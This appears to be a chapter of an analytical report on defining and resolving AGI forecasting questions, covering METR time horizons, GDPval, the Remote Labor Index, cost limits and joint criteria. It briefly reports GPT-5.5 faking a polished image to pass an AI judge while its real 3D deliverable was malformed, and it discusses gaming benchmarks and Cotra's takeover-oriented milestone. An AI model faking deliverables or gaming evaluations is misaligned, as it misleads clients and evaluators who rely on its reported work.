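A time horizon measures how long a person would need to do a task, not how long the machine runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a two-day job in a few hours. They can also be slower. GPT-6 Astra spent about 24 hours on Portal, a game that many people finish in an evening or two. Human working time is a better unit than running time because, if a forecasting question required "24 hours of autonomous operation", a developer could meet it with a slow system or one that mostly waits.

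"Two days" could mean 16 working hours or 48 hours on the clock. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, because people can't work around the clock. By the same convention, a five-day job is 40 hours, not 120, Opus 4.6's horizon is a day and a half of work, and Mythos Preview's just reaches two days.

Both of those results are for a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, less than half a working day. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, so a forecasting question that doesn't state the success rate is ambiguous by about a factor of five.

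At one doubling every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for the original plot, a factor of five takes about nine months, and the factor of three between 8-hour and 24-hour days takes about six. At the seven-month rate that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, the same factors take about 16 and 11 months.

Even an 80 percent success rate is too low for some jobs. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each range of lengths. If 2 percent of those tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. A forecasting question that requires near-perfect reliability on week-long jobs therefore cannot practically be resolved at present.

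The question also has to define a single task, or a system could pass a "40-hour" test by answering 2,000 unrelated emails. A thousand one-hour maths problems take a person a thousand hours, but METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

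The length of the threshold also matters. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because new employees are finishing their induction and starting to justify their salaries at about that point. In a 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold before 2029. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median hardly moved from 20 percent. Neither group thought that AI beating people at a set of day-long tasks would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that a one-day threshold is too short to change many forecasts.

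### Five days at 80 percent a day

Estimating a system's chance of finishing a week-long job from its success rate on one-day jobs requires assumptions about how the steps combine. Suppose the job consists of five one-day steps, the system has an 80 percent chance of completing each, and a single failure ruins the whole job. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of finishing the week, the system would need a success rate of about 95.6 percent on each step.

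If the system notices and repairs three out of four of its failures, its success rate per step rises from 80 to 95 percent, and its chance of finishing the week rises from 33 to 77 percent. Models have become better at recovering from errors. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1, a later OpenAI model, failed for that reason. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, though the tasks it failed were harder.

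Failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a system can do every step of 80 percent of week-long jobs and can't do the others at all, its chance on a randomly chosen job is 80 percent, not the 33 percent implied by five independent days at 80 percent each. METR's curve partly accounts for this clustering. It gives the model in the earlier example a 57 percent chance on an eight-hour task and a 30 percent chance on a 40-hour task, whereas five independent days at 57 percent each would give only 6 percent.

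But the curve could easily overstate how well a system would do in real jobs. If the bookkeeper's replacement uses the wrong exchange rate on Monday and doesn't notice, the mistake carries into every later day's work. Very few tasks in the suite behind the horizons in the table above penalize a single error like that, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR's November update added longer tasks. A definition that includes week-long work should therefore require tests on whole week-long jobs instead of deriving the result from shorter ones.

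### How much help "unaided" allows

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Hardly any employee could meet that standard for a week, because people have to ask what a client meant, request passwords and wait for a manager to approve payments.

None of the tasks used to measure those horizons involves a conversation with a person, so the horizons don't determine how much human feedback to allow. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with no feedback at all, and he says there is no right answer.

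A forecasting question could let the system ask people for information and permission, since only the client knows which supplier she prefers and only the manager can authorise a payment. It could count a run as a failure if a person does any part of the job, which includes pointing out a bug, suggesting a better approach, restarting the system when it gets stuck or picking the best of ten attempts. It could also cap the permitted help at, say, 15 minutes of a person's time per working day. The people who set the human benchmark should get the same help.

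### Forecasts for a day-long task

In the eighth wave of LEAP, Forecasting Research asked when a model would reach 80 percent success on METR's software tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. That threshold is one working day at the stricter success rate, so models should meet a five-day requirement later.

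The experts' date looks late compared with the trend. Going from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or between five and a half and ten months at the two rates above. The panel also forecast the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Mythos result, which METR published on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, had already passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two.

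Many panellists had probably answered before they saw it. Others may expect the trend to slow, or doubt that METR will have enough long tasks to confirm the result. METR called its task suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The survey question depends on both the ability and its measurement, and the measurement could easily come later than the ability.

### Software tasks and other work

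Critics object that METR's tasks don't resemble most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why, if models can do hour-long tasks, people still write so many of their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. It suggests that people may underuse AI, but that the systems' limitations also matter.

METR largely accepts that its numbers apply only to software and similar work. Its follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that gap still held, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes for such work.

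METR replies that horizons in other domains are also growing exponentially, so those domains are behind software but following a similar path. A gap of 40 to 100 times equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling and three to four years at seven. The choice of domain can therefore shift a resolution date by more than the choice between 50 and 80 percent, or between 8-hour and 24-hour days.

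Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment, a resource that runs out or a need to coordinate with others. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points.

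They found no sign of slower progress on the messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the cleaner and the messier half. This is only mildly reassuring, because even the messier half was fairly tidy compared with office work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons than METR's. He writes that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 percent success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. These data are also biased, because employees choose which jobs to hand over and may choose harder ones as models improve. But they come from the kind of work that a definition of AGI is meant to cover, and METR's November results on judgement support the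 same conclusion. A question about multi-day office work should therefore not resolve on a software horizon alone.

### Who timed the longest tasks

The other main objection is that most of the human times for long tasks are estimates. In the enlarged suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR calculates that 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take four.

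The errors could push horizons in either direction. The longest listed task times are probably overestimates on average, because a task can reach the top of the list through error as well as real difficulty. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. But METR's method also ignores people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

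METR replies that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours and even large timing errors barely change its slope. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this, since the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Kwa concedes that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if it consistently over- or underestimated the length of the long tasks. The reply helps a forecaster extend the trend, but it doesn't help a resolver decide whether a model has passed 40 hours, because that depends on the model's horizon rather than the trend's slope.

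A few tasks can also change the measured horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, on publicly known topics that a developer could train for. When METR excluded its public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects the noise in a small set of tasks.

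Time horizons also depend on who is timed. In one experiment, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to fix the same problems. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer. A 40-hour job for a newcomer might take an experienced employee a day, so forecasters should specify whose hours a question counts.

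A direct test of week-long work would avoid much of this, but it would be expensive. Suppose testers collected 20 jobs from several professions and had three people do each one, at about 40 hours per person. That would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, almost as much as the 2,529 hours behind all of METR's original study. If a system then completed 16 of the 20 jobs, its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent.

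## Real-world value: whether the work is worth paying for

A system could finish 16 out of 20 week-long jobs and still not be worth employing. Its reports might need so much correction that a client would refuse to pay, or they might cost more to produce than a good consultant charges. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", so a question writer who follows it needs a test of value. She can have professionals grade the work, ask whether a client would accept it, cap its cost, or look at how companies use the system and what they earn from it.

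### Graded against a professional

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether a model's work is as good as a professional's. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product and, within them, the 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few would take weeks.

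For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human 47.6 percent of the time. Scores then rose quickly, to 74 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026 (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*) and 84.9 percent for the later GPT-5.5 (BestHub, *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA*).

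These scores count ties as well as wins, so parity is above 50 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent. With the same share of ties, a second professional exactly as good as the first would win 43 percent and score 57 percent. Opus 4.1, at 47.6 percent, was therefore probably more than 2.4 points below parity, while GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly above it. However, the graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, and they could sometimes guess which work came from a model, for example when Grok referred to itself by name.

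A model can beat professionals on these tasks and still be a poor replacement for them. Each prompt contains all the information the model needs, and the model answers once. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or talking to other people, and found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context. A preference rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. An accountant whose reports beat a colleague's 85 percent of the time may still lose her job if one of her other reports contains an invented figure.

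SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, tried to make the work more realistic with GDPx, which it released in November 2026. A model gets up to eight hours in a simulated workplace and has to find the relevant information itself. In one finance task, it works on a private equity deal with about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law. Missing context can't explain the whole gap between 85 and 12 percent, because the tasks come from different fields and GDPx scores whether the work passes, not whether a grader prefers it.

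OpenAI's own successor to GDPval, GDPval v2, uses long projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. But GDPval v2 is an internal benchmark, so a resolver who used it would be relying on OpenAI's evaluation of its own model.

### Accepted by a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects selected from a collection of past freelance work, most of it from Upwork. Each project has a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, videos, music and data analysis. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median price was $200.

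Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of projects that pass the automation rate. The best agent at launch, Manus, reached 2.5 percent. Typical failures included an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, and a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, so they were cheaper than average. A forecasting question should therefore state whether it counts projects or dollars.

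The evaluators' 94.4 percent agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly all the projects failed. Two people who each passed 2.5 percent of the projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex, which is also when a forecasting question is most likely to be close to its threshold.

The rate has since risen to 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The July 2026 leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the same scores but predates GPT-6 Astra, so the best current system would probably do better. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1 percent, so a forecasting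 question with a threshold of 16 percent would need a named source.

Part of the rise comes from a better setup. The first agents had one hour per project and, according to the leaderboard, a budget of $30. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a budget of $150 and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Opus 4.8 had the same help with a budget of $50 and scored about half as much, so the model probably mattered a lot too.

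The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge matched the human results on the older models used to tune it, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this. Question writers should require human evaluators, at least until AI judges can operate professional software well.

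| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Origin | Professionals wrote the tasks | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | A professional rates the work as good as or better than a human's | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
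| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Later in 2026 | 84.9% | 15.8% |

A question about when AI could do "half of real-world digital work" would already have resolved under one of these tests but be far from resolving under the other. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index and to models' weakness with images, video and sound. They think high scores on either test would mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that whole jobs disappear.

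The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or colleagues. Success didn't fall as projects got longer, so the results don't yield a time horizon. The standard also doesn't account for price. A café owner might prefer a decent logo for $5 to a better one for $200, but the cheap one would count as a failure under the index.

### A limit on cost

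LEAP's definition requires the system to beat professionals and to have an inference cost (the cost of running it) of at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour, according to Forecasting Research.

Suppose a bookkeeper takes ten hours to close a small firm's accounts and costs $40 an hour. The job costs $400, so the limit for an AI system is $2,000. A system closes the accounts perfectly but writes 48 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At $50 per million, which was GPT-6 Astra's output price, the job costs $2,400 and the system fails. The developer then cuts the price to $40 per million, the rate OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. The system now does the same job for $1,920 and passes, although it is no more capable.

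Real costs can fall much faster than that. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, performed about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of benchmarks but cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. If costs kept falling at that rate, a limit of five times the human cost would be met only two or three months sooner than a limit equal to the human cost. One pair of models can't establish the rate, but it suggests that the exact limit may not matter much.

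Costs also differ greatly between rival systems. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 percent of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the comparison is uneven, because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. But with a twentyfold difference in cost, one system could easily meet a cost limit that an equally capable one exceeds.

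A cost limit also has to specify which costs it includes. Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task on GDPx, much less than a day of a lawyer's time, but it completed only 12 percent of the tasks, so each success cost about $428. Someone would also have to check which results were successes, and LEAP's limit leaves out the pay for that work because it covers only inference cost.

"Equivalent human labour" is ambiguous too. The average project in the Remote Labor Index paid about $22 an hour, far less than an American law firm charges. A question should specify which country's wages it uses and from what year, because the same system could meet the criterion at Zurich wages but not at Manila wages.

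### What companies do and earn

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder by what a company would choose rather than by grading individual tasks. An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose AI writes 95 percent of the company's code, but the product doesn't work without the remaining 5 percent, which AI can't write. If forced to choose, the company would keep the humans, who can write all the code, though more slowly. It would choose the AI only if the AI could do the whole job well enough.

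That is a demanding test of usefulness, but no company is likely to face the choice, so a resolver would have to guess. One clue is how much AI speeds up programmers, but the size of the speedup is disputed. A METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thinks this range is too low. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated about 4 times.

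Profit is easier to observe. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. They later agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim to have reached AGI. If the systems only have to be capable of generating that much, someone has to forecast the profits. Requiring actual profits would make the date of AGI depend on sales.

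A company can also reach a profit threshold without AGI, or have AGI and fall short of it. Alphabet made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody called its advertising system AGI. If AI systems did $500 billion of work a year, one company with no rivals and a 40 percent margin would make $200 billion, while five equal rivals with 5 percent margins would make $5 billion each. The systems could be identical, but only the company without rivals would reach the threshold in its first year.

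Competition is already affecting prices. In the weeks before OpenAI cut Astra's token prices by 20 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on the same broad index with a lower launch price, according to Mynavi News. On Upwork, contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average pay per contract fell 13 percent, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Those figures imply that total spending on these contracts rose by about 65 percent. Measuring AI's value by contracts, spending or price would therefore give three very different answers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects, probably because it covers a different mix of work.

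Some of the value never shows up as revenue. When a shop owner translates a leaflet with ChatGPT instead of hiring a translator, a $100 order disappears and the AI company may earn a few cents. A drop in orders doesn't prove that AI is replacing workers, though. Huxiu reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell 19.1 percent, and a weak economy could produce the same pattern.

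Law and trust can also hold back a capable system. If only a licensed auditor may sign a company's accounts, an excellent AI auditor can't replace her until the law changes. Developers restrict their own products too. Gemini 4 Carbon came second on GDPx when only selected cybersecurity teams could use it, so its revenue would have been a poor measure of its ability. SemiAnalysis found that GPT-6 Astra would have come first without the three fields in which safety filters interfered with the work.

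Even without such barriers, adoption takes time. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to spread widely, and gives this as a reason to test models directly.

### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter about the future of AI, would rather forecast something more concrete than AGI. At the start of 2026, she disagreed with people such as the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She argued that people can do useful mental work that Opus 4.5 couldn't, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought a better harness wouldn't fully solve this, because AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

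The value tests mostly support Cotra. Opus 4.5 scored 3.75 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, even though the index is weighted towards visual projects. But Cotra doesn't find the dispute very interesting. She thinks the term AGI is so vague that people will inevitably loosen its definition as AI improves.

Her alternative is a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, robots and power plants, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first they would have to keep the electricity on and repair the data centres. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. To keep growing, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and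 invent new technology.

A self-sufficient AI population requires deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run a power station but never do so because people still run it. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who disagrees with that disagrees with her about the future, not just about the definition of a word. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

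Cotra's milestone suits her purpose, which is to judge whether AI systems could take over the world, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. The milestone is much less useful to someone planning for office automation, because AI could do every desk job while people still built the power stations. It is also hard to resolve, because nobody can run the experiment and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and it isn't clear whether they could be replaced.

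### Whether to include a value test

The best argument for value tests is that they are harder to train for than puzzles or exams. If thousands of firms keep paying for a system to do their accounts, it can do accounts, however the developer trained it. The argument is much weaker for GDPval, because a developer could train on its 220 public tasks. Revenue from real customers also doesn't establish breadth, since a company could earn a lot from coding alone.

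Revenue and adoption arrive late and depend on wages, laws and competitors as well as on the system. They suit a question about when AI will change the economy, but in a question about when AGI exists, they add years of delay unrelated to what the system can do. Profit thresholds therefore belong in questions about deployment, while a question about capability should test the system on samples of work and cap the cost of completing them.

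Mazeika and colleagues have a measure that combines the two, which they call autoflation. It is the fall in the cost of a fixed set of projects when the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, does each one:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost}, \text{AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

If an AI can't complete a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the measure uses the human price. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and an AI completes the first two for $10 and $50 but fails the third. The total falls from $1,000 to $760, an autoflation of 24 percent. Because the human prices stay fixed, the measure avoids the problem in OpenAI's charter, where work becomes less "economically valuable" as AI makes it cheap.

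The fixed set of projects is the weak point, because it becomes outdated and developers can learn what is in it. A question writer could instead have testers collect 100 projects that clients commissioned in the three months before the test, including some that require conversations with the client. The original clients would compare the AI's work with a second freelancer's without knowing which was which. Failed attempts and the time spent checking them would count toward the cost limit.

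## Joining the criteria: one system, all tests

A question writer with a test for each criterion still has to join them. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* joins them with the word "all". A single AI system must match human experts in at least five domains, adapt to entirely new tasks without task-specific retraining, and do multi-day work of measurable value. It must also either be widely recognized as AGI by credible researchers or major labs, or meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

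A question resolves when its last condition is met if "and" joins the conditions, and when the first is met if "or" joins them. Suppose the best system reaches expert level in 2026, adapts to new tasks in 2027 and finishes multi-day work in 2029. If researchers widely call it AGI in 2028 but it doesn't meet the charter's definition until 2035, the Manifold question resolves in 2029.

Forecasters therefore have to work out which requirement will be met last. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of just two requirements in the underlying Metaculus question, Montezuma's Revenge and the unified system. That was a good reason, since the Metaculus question was still open in October 2026. A question can also stay open because nobody has tested a system on one of the requirements.

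A single test can also implicitly require several abilities at once. The LessWrong user rocket points out that an experienced judge in an adversarial Turing test will focus on whatever AI is known to be bad at. To pass, a system has to reach human level even in its weakest domain, and by then it will probably be far above human level in the others. Rocket therefore considers the test a lagging indicator and would rather ask when AI can automate AI research.

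### How the probabilities combine

A forecaster might give a system an 80 percent chance of meeting the breadth criterion by 2030, 70 percent for adaptation and 60 percent for long autonomous work. If the three are independent, the chance that it meets all of them is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 percent.

If they aren't independent, the answer could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent. Picture 100 equally likely futures. The system fails on breadth in 20 of them, on adaptation in 30 and on long work in 40. If these failures never coincide, they use up 90 futures and leave 10 in which it passes everything. If they overlap as much as possible, the 40 futures with a failure on long work include all the others, and 60 remain. For any number of criteria, n, with separate probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

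$$\max\left(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The true figure is probably in the upper part of that range, because progress on each criterion depends on many of the same factors. Developers tend to improve one model at many things at once, with more chips and better training methods. A war that cut off the supply of chips would delay progress on every criterion. Weak memory hurts both lasting learning and week-long projects.

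A simple model shows the size of the effect. It assumes a 60 percent chance that AI progress is fast, in which case the chances of meeting the three criteria are 96, 90 and 84 percent. If progress is slow, they are 56, 40 and 24 percent. The overall chances are still 80, 70 and 60 percent. But the chance of meeting all three is about 73 percent if progress is fast and 5 percent if it is slow, which makes 46 percent overall, compared with 34 percent if the criteria were independent. It stays below 60 percent, the chance of meeting the hardest criterion, because the model also includes causes that affect only one criterion.

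Joining criteria delays the median as well. Suppose each of three criteria has a 50 percent chance of being met by 2028, 70 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2032. If the criteria are independent, the chance that all three are met is 12.5 percent by 2028, 34 percent by 2030 and 51 percent by 2032. The joint median is then about 2032, four years after each separate median. It would be 2028 only if the criteria were always met together. Using the latest of the separate medians as the joint median is therefore a mistake unless one criterion is clearly far behind the rest.

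People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48 percent chance of winning and the single draw had a 50 percent chance. The usual explanation is that people start from the 90 percent and don't adjust far enough. Someone who finds each condition of an AGI question likely can easily make the same mistake about all of them together. The Manifold question's price was 50 percent. If its four conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84 percent. Only ten people had traded, though, so the price is little evidence of bias.

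A forecaster who multiplies the separate chances as if they were unrelated makes the opposite mistake. She can avoid both mistakes by estimating the chance of meeting each criterion, assuming the system has met the earlier ones. If she gives breadth 80 percent, adaptation 80 percent given breadth, and long work 75 percent given both, her joint forecast is the product, 48 percent.

### What counts as one system

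Unless the criteria require one system to pass every test, different systems could pass different tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives separate mathematics and software engineering scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A question that required 170 in mathematics and 167 in software engineering would have resolved "yes" if the two models' scores could be combined, but "no" if one model had to reach both.

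The wording of this rule varies a lot. Metaculus excludes bundles of specialised programs, and the copy of its text in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* adds that requiring the system to explain its reasoning isn't meant as an extra test of introspection. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus, an AI sceptic, and Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser. The bet bars using ten completely separate systems for its ten tasks, but it lets developers do some tailoring, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. The loosest wording is in an older bet, whose list is reproduced in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Several items on that list accept "a model/ensemble of models".

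Delegation makes it harder to decide what counts as one system. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model can command and evaluate subagents, including agents that run other models. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes users who have Anthropic's models call GPT-6.2 Astra for computer use or hard technical work.

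There is a good case for counting a system that delegates tasks to several models as one system. A client who hires an AI bookkeeper doesn't care how many models are inside, and at GPT-5's launch ChatGPT used a router to send each request to a faster or a slower model. But if any delegation counts, a ten-line program that recognises each test and forwards it to the right specialist would also be one system, and the one-system rule would not exclude any collection of specialists.

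A sensible compromise is to judge the product as ordinary customers get it. The developer specifies the whole system before the first test, including any models it calls, and can't change it between tests. Some tasks should also be a surprise, because a ten-line program that just forwards tasks to specialist models has nowhere to send a task that nobody prepared a specialist for.

"The same system" also needs a meaning for each of the following:

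- Weights. Every test should start from the same weights, even if the system updates them itself as it learns.
- Harness. One general harness should serve for everything. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3 percent in the Standard one, so a developer who could pick a harness for each test would gain a lot.
- Settings. The system may decide to think longer about a hard task, as a person would, but the developer shouldn't choose the setting after seeing the scores. According to Zvi, Claude Fable 5.2 leads one broad index at its maximum setting and ties with its rivals one step below.
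- Budget. A fixed sum per task makes little sense when one task takes minutes and another a week, so a multiple of the human cost is better.

The budget rule can matter even between models in the same family. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run cost about $4,100, or $75 a game, roughly four times what ARC Prize paid a person who finished a game. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost about 19 times as much as a person. Only GPT-6.2 Astra's run would meet a limit of five times the human cost, like the one in LEAP's definition.

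The joint criteria also need a rule for repeated attempts. A system with a 50 percent chance of passing each of four independent tests has about a 6 percent chance of passing all four in one sitting. If it can try each test up to three times and keep its best results, that chance rises to 59 percent. Requiring all the passes to come from one sitting prevents this increase.

### Which questions test what

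The Manifold question seems to be the only one among the better-known questions and bets that states breadth, adaptation and long autonomous work together.

| Question or bet | Breadth | Adaptation | Long autonomous work | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four varied tests | A cap on practice at one game | No | No | All, one system |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four varied tests | No | No | No | All, one system |
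| Forecasting Research, LEAP wave 8 | Every non-physical occupation | Not separately | Not separately | Cost limit | Every occupation |
| Manifold, Hendrycks score | Ten mental abilities | Partly | No | No | More than 95 points |
| Wadhwa and Marcus | Five tasks | An unfamiliar kitchen | A large program | No | Any three |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks | New video games | Whole books | No | Any eight |
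| Manifold, drop-in remote worker | Remote jobs | In a draft list | In a draft list | Cheaper or faster than hiring | Unfinished |
| Manifold, AGI by 2030 | Five domains | New tasks, no retraining | Multi-day work | "Measurable" value | All, one system |

The question that covers the most is also among the vaguest. It sets no limit on "minimal instruction", no success rate for "multi-day" work, and no minimum for "measurable value", so a system that earned one dollar would meet that last condition. The Metaculus questions cover less, but they have numbers that a resolver can check.

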